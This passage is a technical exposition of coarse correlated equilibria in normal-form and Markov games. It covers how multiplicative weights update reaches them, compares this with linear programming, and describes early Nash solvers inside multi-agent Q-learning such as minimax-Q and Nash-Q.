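# Approximate coarse correlated equilibria by multiplicative weights, and when they can replace a Nash equilibrium solver

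## Games, equilibria and the value of correlated play

Game theory studies situations in which each player's result depends on what the others do. A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a probability distribution over the players' combined actions from which no player could gain, on average, by opting out in advance and playing one fixed action instead. A Nash equilibrium is stricter because the players must also randomise independently of one another.

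Equilibria are much easier to find when players' actions don't have to be independent. If every player runs multiplicative weights update (MWU), a learning rule that shifts probability towards actions with a good past record, their average joint play quickly approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) in any finite game. Nobody knows an efficient method for finding Nash equilibria in general, and most specialists doubt that one exists. Since 2020, researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn by acting in a shared environment) have therefore computed a CCE where their algorithms used to compute a Nash equilibrium. Whether this substitution is safe depends on the game and on how the result is used.

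### Normal-form games and the Nash equilibrium

In a normal-form game, each player has a finite list of actions, all players choose simultaneously, and their choices together determine each player's payoff. Two tables of payoffs describe a two-player game. If the row player chooses row $i$ and the column player chooses column $j$, they receive $a_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$ respectively. The game is zero-sum if $a_{ij} + b_{ij} = 0$ for every $i$ and $j$, and general-sum if the payoffs are unrestricted.

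A player may also choose at random. A mixed strategy gives each action a probability, say $x_i$ for the rows and $y_j$ for the columns. The pair $(x, y)$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every fixed row $i'$ and every fixed column $j'$,

$$\sum_{i,j} x_i y_j a_{ij} \ge \sum_j y_j a_{i'j} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{i,j} x_i y_j b_{ij} \ge \sum_i x_i b_{ij'}.$$

We only need to check deviations to fixed actions, since a randomised deviation earns a weighted average of what fixed actions earn. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) assumes that players act "without collaboration or communication". The product $x_i y_j$ encodes that assumption, because learning which row was played gives no information about the column. Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium.

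Players can earn less when they choose their actions independently than when they correlate them. A game from Lloyd Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1963), with three actions per player, makes the loss easy to see. The version here swaps the labels 2 and 3 for both players' actions. The row player earns 1 by matching the column player's action. The column player earns 1 by choosing the action one step after the row player's, with 1 following 3. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

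| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose uniformly at random. Suppose the row player sometimes uses row 1. This is optimal only if column 1 is at least as likely as any other column, so the column player must sometimes use column 1. Column 1 gives the column player a payoff only against row 3, so row 3 must be at least as likely as any other row. The same reasoning leads from row 3 to column 3, then to row 2, column 2 and back to row 1. All three rows are therefore equally likely, and so are all three columns. Each player's expected payoff is 1/3. A third of the time, the players land on one of the three cells where both get zero, which they cannot avoid without coordinating.

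Shapley built the game as a counterexample to the conjecture that fictitious play always leads to a Nash equilibrium. In fictitious play, an early learning procedure, each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the opponent's past frequencies. *Fictitious Play in 3×3 Games* (Sparrow, van Strien and Harris, 2007) shows that play in this game cycles through (row 1, column 2), (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 3), (3, 1) and (1, 1). Shapley calculated that each stay in a cell is eventually about ten times as long as the previous stay there, so the frequencies never settle. The cycle avoids the three cells where both players get zero. Without any agreement, the players together get 1 per round, compared with 2/3 at the Nash equilibrium.

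### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, introduced an equilibrium that allows for such coordination. The usual story involves a mediator, who draws a pair $(i, j)$ from a joint distribution $p$ that both players know, and then privately recommends row $i$ to one and column $j$ to the other. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium (CE) if obeying is always a best choice given one's own recommendation. For the row player this means

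$$\sum_j p_{ij}\, a_{ij} \ge \sum_j p_{ij}\, a_{i'j} \qquad \text{for every recommended row } i \text{ and alternative } i',$$

and for the column player the same with $b$ and with the sums running over rows. The everyday example in Roughgarden's lectures *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) is a traffic light: a driver who sees green can infer that the cross traffic sees red, and does best to go.

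Suppose the mediator in Shapley's game draws one of the six cells with nonzero payoffs, each with probability 1/6. Each player then earns 1/2 on average. A row player told to play row 2 knows that the column player is equally likely to play column 2 or column 3. Rows 2 and 3 each give an expected payoff of 1/2 and row 1 gives 0, so the row player cannot gain by deviating. A column player told to play column 2 faces row 1 or row 2 with equal probability, and the same reasoning applies. The distribution is therefore a correlated equilibrium, and it gives each player 50% more than the Nash equilibrium does. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because independent mixtures cannot put positive probability on exactly these six cells.

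The coarse version goes back to Moulin and Vial in 1978. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes it as a choice that each player makes before the mediator reveals anything: either commit to following the recommendation, whatever it turns out to be, or ignore the mediator and play something else. A distribution $p$ is a CCE if, for every fixed $i'$ and $j'$,

$$\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\, a_{ij} \ge \sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\, a_{i'j} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\, b_{ij} \ge \sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\, b_{ij'}.$$

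These become exactly the Nash inequalities when $p_{ij} = x_i y_j$, so a Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent. Ostrovski and van Strien (2013) point out in *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* that if $p_{ij}$ is the fraction of rounds in which actions $i$ and $j$ were played together, the gap between the two sides is the player's external regret, that is, how much more the best fixed action would have earned on average.

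The six-cell distribution passes this test. A row player who opts out and always plays row 1 wins only when the mediator tells the column player to play column 1, which happens a third of the time. The expected payoff from opting out is therefore 1/3, compared with 1/2 for staying in, and by symmetry every other fixed action also gives 1/3.

A CCE need not be a CE. For example, suppose the mediator favours the row player by putting probability 2/9 on each of the three cells where the row player wins and 1/9 on each of the three where the column player wins. The row player then earns 2/3 and the column player 1/3. This is a CCE because a column player who opts out and commits to one column also gets 1/3. But when the mediator recommends column 2, the row player is on row 2 with probability 2/3, and switching to column 3 would win in all of those cases. Always playing one column ahead of the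 recommendation, cyclically, doubles the column player's payoff to 2/3, so the distribution is not a CE.

### How the three concepts nest

Every Nash equilibrium is a CE. The players randomise independently, so a recommendation carries no information about the other player's action. Each action that a player uses with positive probability is a best reply to the opponent's mixture, so obeying is optimal whatever the mediator recommends.

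Every CE is a CCE, because for any alternative row $i'$, summing the CE inequalities over all recommended rows $i$ gives the CCE inequality for $i'$. If no recommendation makes switching to $i'$ worthwhile, then always switching to $i'$ is not worthwhile either. Since a Nash equilibrium always exists, so do a CE and a CCE.

The sets also differ in shape. The CE and CCE conditions are linear in the probabilities $p_{ij}$, so a mixture of two equilibria of the same kind is again an equilibrium of that kind, and *A Lyapunov Optimization Approach to Repeated Stochastic Games* (2013) describes both sets as closed, bounded and convex. In a 3×3 game, CCE requires six inequalities and CE requires twelve, and a linear program can find a solution to either system. The Nash conditions contain products of the two players' unknown probabilities, and a mixture of two Nash equilibria is usually not a Nash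 equilibrium.

Learning algorithms reach these equilibria only approximately. A distribution is an ε-approximate CCE if no player can gain more than ε in expected payoff by switching to a fixed action. An ε-approximate Nash equilibrium satisfies the same condition, with the players randomizing independently.

*Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) defines an approximate CE by letting the deviating player use any rule that maps each recommendation to a replacement, and requiring that the total expected gain be at most ε. Counting only one replacement at a time would be too lenient, as an example in *Small-Support Approximate Correlated Equilibria* (2013) shows. Suppose the mediator draws a number from 1 to $k$ at random and recommends it to every player. Each recommendation comes up with probability $1/k$, so replacing it gains at most $1/k$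 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. When $k$ is large, this distribution would count as nearly an equilibrium for any such payoffs.

In Shapley's game, every CCE gives each player at least the Nash equilibrium payoff of 1/3. Some column is played with probability at least 1/3, and the row player could commit to the best response to that column, so the row player's expected payoff in a CCE must be at least 1/3. The same argument applies to the column player.

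That ranking does not hold for games in general, and it depends on features of the payoffs that don't affect incentives. Suppose the row player receives a bonus whenever the column player picks column 1. The bonus doesn't change how the rows compare, so the equilibria stay the same, but the row player may now rank them differently. Ostrovski and van Strien proved that such changes can turn any two-player game whose only Nash equilibrium uses every action into one where fictitious play gives both players a higher payoff than the equilibrium does. They also found games, apparently rarer, in which the Nash equilibrium gives the higher payoff.

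### Markov games

Markov games, which Shapley introduced in 1953, model strategic situations that last more than one move and in which current choices affect later positions. An episode has a horizon of $H$ steps. At each step $h$, the players see the current state $s$ and simultaneously choose actions $a$ and $b$, and each player $i$ receives a reward $r_{i,h}(s,a,b)$. The environment then draws the next state from a distribution $P_h(\cdot \mid s,a,b)$.

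A policy is a plan for the whole episode. In its simplest form, the Markov policy, it assigns a probability distribution over actions to each state and step and ignores how play got there. A joint policy $\pi$ assigns a distribution over pairs of actions, and so allows correlation. If the players randomise independently it is a product policy. One player's own part of it, with the correlation discarded, is that player's marginal policy. (Discarding the correlation from the six-cell distribution in Shapley's game leaves two uniform marginals, and the payoffs fall back from 1/2 to 1/3.)

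Two functions keep the accounts. The value $V_{i,h}(s)$ is the total reward that player $i$ can expect from step $h$ to the end, starting in state $s$, when everyone follows $\pi$. The action value $Q_{i,h}(s,a,b)$ is the same total when the players take actions $a$ and $b$ first and follow $\pi$ from then on. The definitions that Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021) give in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* for the zero-sum case carry over to general payoffs once each player has functions of their own:

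$$Q_{i,h}(s,a,b) = r_{i,h}(s,a,b) + \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_h(\cdot \mid s,a,b)}\, V_{i,h+1}(s'), \qquad V_{i,h}(s) = \sum_{a,b} \pi_h(a,b \mid s)\, Q_{i,h}(s,a,b),$$

with $V_{i,H+1} = 0$, because nothing follows the last step.

At a fixed state and step, the numbers $Q_{i,h}(s,a,b)$ form the payoff tables of a normal-form game, called the stage game. Treating the entire Markov game as a single normal-form game, with complete policies as actions, would make the tables too large to use. With two actions per player, ten states and ten steps, each player has $2^{100}$ deterministic Markov policies, but there are only a hundred stage games, each with four cells.

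A small example with two states, a gate and an arena, and a horizon of two steps makes the dependence on the future concrete. Play starts at the gate, where each player chooses Go or Stay. Staying pays 0.4 at once and going pays nothing. If both go, the second step takes place in the arena, where they play Shapley's game. Otherwise they remain at the gate and the second step pays zero. Write $v$ for the value of the arena to each player. The stage game at the gate in the first step is then:

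| | Go | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Go | $v$, $v$ | 0, 0.4 |
| Stay | 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If the players will use the Nash equilibrium in the arena, $v$ is 1/3. Staying is then better whatever the other player does, so both stay. If they will use the six-cell distribution, $v$ is 1/2. Going is then the best reply to an opponent who goes, so there is a second equilibrium in which both go and earn 1/2. The rewards at the gate are the same in both cases. Choosing an equilibrium for a late stage game changes the payoffs and equilibria of every stage game that leads to it.

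The example also shows the standard solution method, backward induction, which solves the stage games of the last step, enters the resulting values in the stage games of the step before, and continues back to the first step. This method works for the CCE. A joint policy is an ε-approximate CCE of the Markov game if no player can gain more than ε by committing, before the episode begins, to another policy while the rest keep to their parts. If the policy prescribes a δ-approximate CCE in every stage game, it is an $H\delta$-approximate CCE of the Markov game. At the last step, a deviating player gains at most δ. One step earlier, the player gains at most δ in the current stage game plus at most δ from deviating later. Over $H$ steps, the total gain is at most $H\delta$.

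The argument relies on the deviator committing before hearing any recommendation. Anagnostides and colleagues give an example where it fails for a more demanding kind of equilibrium, in which the mediator gives each player a complete policy at the outset. One player first chooses between a sure payoff of 5/4 and a second stage, where the mediator tosses a coin to decide whether this player gets 2 or 1. The second stage pays 3/2 on average, so backward induction prescribes it. But a player who has seen the whole policy knows the result of the coin toss, and takes the 5/4 whenever the second stage would pay only 1. In a CCE, the player must decide whether to deviate without that information, so they compare 5/4 with the average of 3/2 and have no incentive to deviate.

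## How multiplicative weights reaches an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium (1957 to 2000)

Backward induction requires an equilibrium for each stage game it produces. Players can reach a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) of such a game without anyone solving the inequalities that define it, as long as each player follows a rule that keeps external regret low. Multiplicative weights update (MWU) is the standard rule for this. The result took about forty years to assemble because statisticians, computer scientists and economists each found part of it while working on other questions.

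### One player against an unknown opponent

In 1957 the statistician James Hannan proved that a player who knows nothing about the opponents can do as well, in the long run, as the best fixed action. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, state the theorem in terms of external regret. Under Hannan's procedure, the limit of the player's average regret is at most zero with probability one, whatever the other players do. In a companion paper, *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies*, they named this property after Hannan.

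The player has to randomise, because an opponent who can predict the next action could give it a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. After $T$ rounds the player's total payoff would be 0, while the best single action out of $A$ would have earned at least $T(1 - 1/A)$. Fictitious play has this weakness because it always picks the best reply to past play. Hannan fixed this by adding random noise to the actions' past payoffs and then playing the action with the highest total.

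Computer scientists arrived at the same problem through forecasting. Arora, Hazan and Kale, in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, illustrate it with a forecaster who must predict every morning whether a stock will rise or fall, after hearing from $n$ experts who may or may not be competent. Following the majority doesn't work, because the majority may be wrong every day. In 1994 Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published the weighted majority algorithm, in which all experts start with equal weight, the forecaster follows the heavier side, and any expert who errs loses a fraction $\beta$ of their weight. If the best expert makes $m$ mistakes, the forecaster makes at most

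$$2(1+\beta)\,m + \frac{2 \ln n}{\beta}.$$

The proof compares the total weight with the best expert's weight. Whenever the forecaster errs, at least half of the total weight belonged to experts who erred, so the total is multiplied by at most $1 - \beta/2$. The total is also never less than the best expert's weight, which is $(1-\beta)^m$ after $m$ mistakes. The forecaster therefore cannot make many mistakes if the best expert makes few. With 100 experts, the best of whom errs on 100 days, and with $\beta$ around 0.21, the forecaster errs on at most 285 days.

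The factor of 2 arises because the forecaster is deterministic. If one expert always predicts a rise and another always predicts a fall, any deterministic forecaster can be wrong every day, while one of the two experts is wrong at most half the time. Arora and colleagues show that the factor disappears if the forecaster picks a rise or a fall at random, with probability proportional to the total weight of the experts predicting it. In the example, this lowers the bound to 143 expected mistakes.

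Littlestone and Warmuth's experts were either right or wrong. In *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (1996), Freund and Schapire adapted the weight update to options with losses of any size, so an expert could be an action in a game as well as a forecaster. Their version became known as Hedge. In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996), they used the rule to play repeated games. This gave a short proof of von Neumann's min-max theorem, by which each player in a zero-sum game can secure the game's value without knowing the opponent's strategy. The proof also gave a way to solve such games approximately. *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999) gave a fuller account for economists. By then, according to Arora and colleagues, researchers in computational geometry, operations research and statistics had independently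 discovered much the same update.

### The algorithm and its regret

Suppose a player has $A$ actions, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and play lasts $T$ rounds. MWU has one parameter, the step size $\eta > 0$.

1. Give every action the weight $w_1(a) = 1$.
2. In round $t$, play action $a$ with probability $x_t(a) = w_t(a)/W_t$, where $W_t$ is the sum of all the weights.
3. Observe the payoff $u_t(a)$ that each action would have earned in this round, including the actions not played, and set $w_{t+1}(a) = w_t(a)\, e^{\eta u_t(a)}$. Return to step 2.

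An action's weight is thus the exponential of $\eta$ times its total past payoff. Under a small $\eta$ the probabilities drift slowly. Under a very large one nearly all the probability lands on the action with the best record, which is fictitious play. (Players who see only the payoff of the action they took need a modified rule and more rounds.)

The regret bound follows from tracking the total weight $W_t$, known as the potential, just as in the forecasting proof. In one round it grows by the factor

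$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} = \sum_a x_t(a)\, e^{\eta u_t(a)} \le e^{\eta \langle x_t, u_t\rangle + \eta^2/8},$$

where $\langle x_t, u_t\rangle = \sum_a x_t(a) u_t(a)$ is the player's expected payoff in round $t$. The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma. To verify it, take the logarithm of the sum and treat it as a function of $\eta$. At $\eta = 0$ the function is zero and its slope is $\langle x_t, u_t\rangle$. Its second derivative is always the variance of the payoff under some reweighting of the actions, and a quantity confined to an interval of length 1 has variance at most 1/4. Taylor's theorem then gives the term $\eta^2/8$.

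Since $W_1 = A$, multiplying the growth factors over $T$ rounds gives an upper limit on the final potential. The weight of any single action $a$ gives a lower limit:

$$\eta \sum_t u_t(a) \;\le\; \ln W_{T+1} \;\le\; \ln A + \eta \sum_t \langle x_t, u_t\rangle + \frac{\eta^2 T}{8}.$$

Dividing by $\eta$ and choosing the best fixed action for $a$ bounds the external regret:

$$\max_a \sum_t u_t(a) - \sum_t \langle x_t, u_t\rangle \;\le\; \frac{\ln A}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

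The first term accounts for regret from starting without knowing which action is best, and it falls as the step size $\eta$ grows. The second accounts for regret from overreacting to individual rounds, and it rises with $\eta$. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln A / T}$ makes the two terms equal, and the regret is then at most $\sqrt{T \ln A/2}$.

The proof makes no assumption about where the payoffs come from, so the bound holds even if an adversary who knows $x_t$ chooses $u_t$. This matters in a game, where the payoffs depend on opponents who are also changing their strategies. But no rule can improve on the order $\sqrt{T \ln A}$ when payoffs may be adversarial, as Li, Wang and Zhang (2025) note in *Near-Optimal Quantum Algorithms for Computing (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria of General-Sum Games*. Players can do better when they all learn in a predictable way, and optimistic MWU takes advantage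 of this.

If payoffs span a range of $B$ instead of 1, the regret bound grows by a factor of $B$. A player who doesn't know $T$ in advance can guess a short horizon and restart the algorithm with double the guess each time it runs out. The restarts multiply the bound by less than 3.5.

### From low regret to an equilibrium

Now let $m$ players run the rule at the same time, each with their own weights. In round $t$, player $i$ uses the mixed strategy $x_t^i$, and the payoff $u_t^i(a)$ of an action is its expected payoff against the strategies that the others are using in that round. The players randomise independently within a round, so the round's joint play is a product distribution. Average these product distributions over time:

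$$\bar\sigma(a_1, \dots, a_m) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t^1(a_1) \cdots x_t^m(a_m).$$

If every player's average regret is at most ε, then $\bar\sigma$ is an ε-approximate CCE. All later uses of MWU in this subject rely on this theorem.

The proof takes one line of algebra. Imagine a mediator who picks one of the $T$ rounds at random, keeps the choice secret, and draws everyone's action from the strategies of that round. A player who follows the recommendation earns the average of $\langle x_t^i, u_t^i\rangle$. A player who ignores it and always plays $a'$ earns the average of $u_t^i(a')$. The gain from opting out is

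$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( u_t^i(a') - \langle x_t^i, u_t^i \rangle \right),$$

which is player $i$'s average regret for not having played $a'$ throughout, and by assumption it is at most ε. The converse holds too: if $\bar\sigma$ is an ε-approximate CCE, nobody's average regret exceeds ε.

Players don't need to know each other's payoffs, and they may use different learning rules as long as each keeps regret low. No single round has to be near an equilibrium.

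The number of rounds follows at once. The average regret of MWU is at most $\sqrt{\ln A/(2T)}$, which is ε or less as soon as

$$T \ge \frac{\ln A}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 100 actions per player and ε = 0.01, this is $4.605/0.0002$, or about 23,000 rounds. The matching step size is $4\varepsilon$, here 0.04. Squaring the number of actions doubles the count, and halving ε quadruples it. The count doesn't depend on the number of players. When players have different numbers of actions, the largest number determines the count.

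Many texts quote a looser bound. Li and colleagues use a regret of $2\sqrt{T \ln A}$ for payoffs between 0 and 1, which would require eight times as many rounds, about 184,000 in the example. Arora and colleagues get $16 \ln A/\varepsilon^2$ rounds for payoffs between −1 and 1, also eight times what the sharper argument gives for that range. These bounds differ only in their constants, but the constant matters when setting a step size or a computing budget.

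### Three rounds of Shapley's game

In Shapley's game, the row player wants to match the column player's action, and the column player wants to be one action ahead. If both start with uniform weights, every action earns 1/3, so MWU multiplies every weight by the same factor and the players stay at the Nash equilibrium. Suppose instead that both players begin with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and use $\eta = 1$, a step size that is far too large for accuracy but makes the movement easy to see.

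Each row's payoff is the probability of the matching column, so the row player's payoffs in round 1 are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The payoffs of columns 1, 2 and 3 are the probabilities of rows 3, 1 and 2, which are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The row player multiplies its three probabilities by $e^{0.5}$, $e^{0.25}$ and $e^{0.25}$, getting 0.824, 0.321 and 0.321, and divides by their sum, 1.466. The column player does the same with the column payoffs.

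| Round | Row probabilities | Column probabilities | Row payoff | Column payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500, 0.250, 0.250 | 0.500, 0.250, 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.562, 0.219, 0.219 | 0.467, 0.300, 0.233 | 0.379 | 0.322 |
| 3 | 0.611, 0.201, 0.188 | 0.416, 0.376, 0.208 | 0.369 | 0.350 |

The row player moves towards row 1 because the column player often plays column 1, and the column player responds by moving towards column 2. Over the three rounds, the row player's average payoff is 0.374, while row 1 alone would have averaged 0.461, a regret of 0.087 per round. The column player averages 0.328, against 0.558 for column 2, a regret of 0.230. The average of the three joint distributions is therefore a 0.230-approximate CCE. The theoretical bound after three rounds is much weaker, at 0.587 per round. Because the starting weights are unequal, the $\ln A$ in the bound becomes the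 logarithm of one over the best action's starting probability, here $\ln 4$.

### Why the average must be joint

In a zero-sum game, the two players' average strategies, computed separately and played independently, form an approximate Nash equilibrium. In a general-sum game they can be far from one, as happens, for example, with fictitious play in Shapley's game.

Because stays in a given cell grow about tenfold with each pass through the six-cell cycle, each stay is about 1.47 times as long as the one just before it. Consider the moment when a long stay at row 2, column 2 comes to an end. The shares of past rounds spent in each cell, from the most recent stay to the oldest, are:

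| Cell (row, column) | 2, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds | 0.353 | 0.241 | 0.164 | 0.112 | 0.077 | 0.052 |

The row player wins in the first, third and fifth of these cells, for an average of 0.59. The best fixed row, row 2, would have won whenever the column player chose column 2, also averaging 0.59. The column player has averaged 0.41, and no fixed column would have earned more. Neither player has any regret, so the joint record is a CCE.

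The row player has used the three rows with frequencies 0.41, 0.41 and 0.19, and the column player has used the three columns with frequencies 0.28, 0.59 and 0.13. If they randomise independently with these frequencies, the row player's payoff drops to 0.38, while switching to row 2 would still give 0.59, so the pair of average strategies is more than 0.2 away from a Nash equilibrium. More rounds don't help, because the same proportions come back in every cycle.

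Any program that uses the theorem must therefore store the strategies from all $T$ rounds or a sample of the joint actions. In *The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games*, Peng and Rubinstein (2024) point out that the resulting distribution is a mixture of at most $T$ product distributions. With ten players, ten actions each and ε = 0.05, MWU needs 461 rounds, so the program stores 46,100 probabilities. A table with one probability per joint action would have ten billion entries.

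### Hart and Mas-Colell's stronger guarantee

Low external regret leads only to a CCE, because external regret compares a player's record with that of playing one fixed action throughout. In 1997 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra described a learning procedure that leads to a correlated equilibrium (CE). In 2000 Hart and Mas-Colell published a simpler one, which they called regret-matching.

Suppose a player last chose action $j$. For every alternative $k$, the player calculates how much higher their average payoff would now be if they had played $k$ in every past round where they played $j$. The player switches to $k$ with a probability proportional to that gain, never switches to an alternative that would have done worse, and otherwise repeats $j$. If everyone does this, the frequencies of joint play approach the set of correlated equilibria with probability one, though they need not settle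 on any one equilibrium in the set.

The chance of repeating the last action is essential. In a game where two players each have two actions and both want to match, they may start out mismatched. If both always switched when the other action looked better, they would alternate forever between the two mismatched outcomes, and no distribution over those outcomes is a CE. With some chance of repeating, one player eventually stays put while the other moves, which breaks the cycle.

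Hart and Mas-Colell saw no reason to expect this kind of learning to reach a Nash equilibrium. The players' shared history coordinates them much as a mediator would, so their actions are unlikely to be independent, which a Nash equilibrium requires them to be. The set of Nash equilibria also lacks the simple convex shape of the CE set, which makes it harder for a simple rule to reach. Both points apply equally to MWU and the CCE.

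They also described a coarse version of regret-matching, which plays each action with probability proportional to its positive external regret. It has no step size to tune and gives every player Hannan's guarantee, so it leads to a CCE. However, its regret bound grows with the square root of the number of actions, while MWU's grows with the square root of that number's logarithm.

Hart and Mas-Colell showed that expected regrets shrink at the rate $1/\sqrt{t}$ under a close relative of regret-matching. They added that no procedure can guarantee a faster rate for actual play, because chance fluctuations alone are of that size when the opponents randomise.

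A CE takes more computation to find than a CCE. Li and colleagues count how many individual payoffs an algorithm must look up when $m$ players have $n$ actions each. Ignoring logarithmic factors, an ε-approximate CCE takes about $mn/\varepsilon^2$ lookups. The best CE methods that also scale with $mn$ multiply $mn$ by a power of $\log(mn)$ whose exponent grows like $1/\varepsilon$, so they are manageable only for large ε.

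### The exact route: linear programming

The CCE conditions are linear, so a computer can also solve them directly. Write $a = (a_1, \dots, a_m)$ for a joint action and $a_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone except player $i$. The linear program has one variable $p(a)$ for each joint action:

$$p(a) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_a p(a) = 1, \qquad \sum_a p(a)\left[ u_i(a) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) \right] \ge 0 \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and action } a_i'.$$

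Any solution to the program is an exact CCE. The program can also maximize an objective, such as the players' total payoff, to find the best CCE by that measure, whereas the approximate CCE that MWU reaches depends on the course of learning.

The sizes of the two computations grow in quite different ways:

| Game | Variables in the linear program | Deviation inequalities | MWU rounds for ε = 0.01 |
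|---|---|---|---|
| 2 players, 3 actions each | 9 | 6 | 5,494 |
| 2 players, 100 actions each | 10,000 | 200 | 23,026 |
| 10 players, 10 actions each | 10,000,000,000 | 100 | 11,513 |

Linear programming is the obvious choice for the smallest game because it finds an exact answer in a few steps, while MWU would need more than 500 billion rounds to reach ε = 0.000001. For the middle game, the choice depends on the accuracy needed. Each MWU round takes about 20,000 multiplications, so reaching 1% accuracy takes about 460 million, which is little work for a laptop. MWU is attractive at that accuracy, but not when six correct digits are needed.

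With ten players, the linear program is too large to write down. Some exact methods avoid listing every variable, but Li and colleagues note that the number of payoffs these methods look up is polynomial in $m$ and $n$ with a high exponent. Plain MWU also becomes slow, because computing a player's expected payoff against nine opponents means averaging over a billion combinations of their actions.

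Sampling gets around this. In each round every player draws one action from their current strategy, and then looks up what each of their own ten actions would have earned against the nine actions that the others drew. The regret bound still holds for these sampled payoffs, since it holds for any sequence. The record of drawn actions is then an approximate CCE, up to the luck of the draws. By a standard concentration inequality (the Azuma–Hoeffding bound), with probability at least $1-\delta$ no player can gain more than

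$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln A}{2T}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{2T}}.$$

For ε = 0.01 and a 1% risk of failure, about 86,000 rounds of 100 lookups each suffice, or 8.6 million lookups in a game whose full payoff tables contain 100 billion numbers. Li and colleagues trace the sampling idea to a 1995 algorithm by Michael Grigoriadis and Leonid Khachiyan for zero-sum games, and show that it extends to CCEs with any number of players. Their quantum algorithm reduces the factor $n$ in the number of lookups to $\sqrt{n}$, but the number of lookups grows slightly faster as ε shrinks.

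MWU is therefore better when there are many players or actions, when an approximate answer is enough, or when payoffs can only be queried one at a time. A linear program is better for small games with known payoffs, especially if small errors would cause problems later, as in backward induction, where errors add up from step to step.

A recent theorem has strengthened the case, at least in theory, for computing an exact CCE by linear programming. Until November 2026, every known polynomial-time method for linear programming was weakly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations may grow with the number of bits needed to write down the data (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). OpenAI's algorithm, which Kalai (2026) dates to 24 November in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, is strongly polynomial, so the limit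 on its operation count depends only on the numbers of variables and constraints. For a two-player game with 100 actions each, the number of operations needed to find an exact CCE now has a fixed limit, however many digits the payoffs have.

MWU never had that dependence on digits, because its number of rounds depends only on the range of the payoffs, the number of actions and ε. The new algorithm also leaves the number of variables unchanged, so a ten-player game still has ten billion.

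## Nash solvers inside learning algorithms and what they cost (1994 to 2020)

By 2000, multiplicative weights update could already approximate a coarse correlated equilibrium of any stage game. The first learning algorithms for Markov games instead computed an exact equilibrium of a stage game at every update. This is slow but feasible for zero-sum stage games, and probably infeasible in the worst case for general-sum ones.

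### The solver in the update

These algorithms extend Q-learning, a method for a single agent in an unknown environment. The agent keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, one for each state and action. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it adjusts one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \,\right].$$

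Here $\alpha$ is a step size and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum estimates the value of the new state $s'$. With two players, that value depends on how both will play there, so a different estimate must replace the maximum.

Michael Littman's minimax-Q (1994) adapts Q-learning to zero-sum Markov games. Its table has an entry for every pair of actions in each state, and its update replaces Q-learning's maximum over next actions with the value of the stage game at $s'$, which is the most the learner can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Suppose the learner has two actions at $s'$, with estimates of 1 and 0 for the first against the opponent's two actions, and 0 and 0.5 for the second. An opponent who knows which action is coming can hold the learner to 0. If the learner plays the first action with probability 1/3 and the second with probability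 2/3, it gets 1/3 on average against either opponent action, so the update uses 1/3.

Littman tested minimax-Q on a simplified two-player soccer game on a small grid. He trained some policies with minimax-Q and others with ordinary Q-learning, froze them, and then trained a new opponent to beat each one. The Q-learning policies, which were deterministic, won none of their games against these opponents, while the minimax-Q policies won more than a third. But minimax-Q had to solve a linear program at each update, and training lasted a million steps. Littman considered the linear programs a weakness and suggested that approximate or iterative solutions might be good enough.

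Junling Hu and Michael Wellman's Nash-Q extended the idea to general-sum games, in a full account published in 2003. Each player $i$ needs a table of its own and also a copy of the other player's table, since an equilibrium depends on both. With two players, one update goes as follows:

1. Observe the actions $a$ and $b$, both rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the new state $s'$.
2. Take the tables $Q_1(s',\cdot,\cdot)$ and $Q_2(s',\cdot,\cdot)$ as the payoffs of a stage game and compute a Nash equilibrium $(x,y)$ of it.
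3. Compute what each player would earn in that equilibrium, $\mathrm{Nash}_i(s') = \sum_{a',b'} x(a')\,y(b')\,Q_i(s',a',b')$.
4. Update both tables:

$$Q_i(s,a,b) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a,b) + \alpha\left[\, r_i + \gamma\,\mathrm{Nash}_i(s') \,\right].$$

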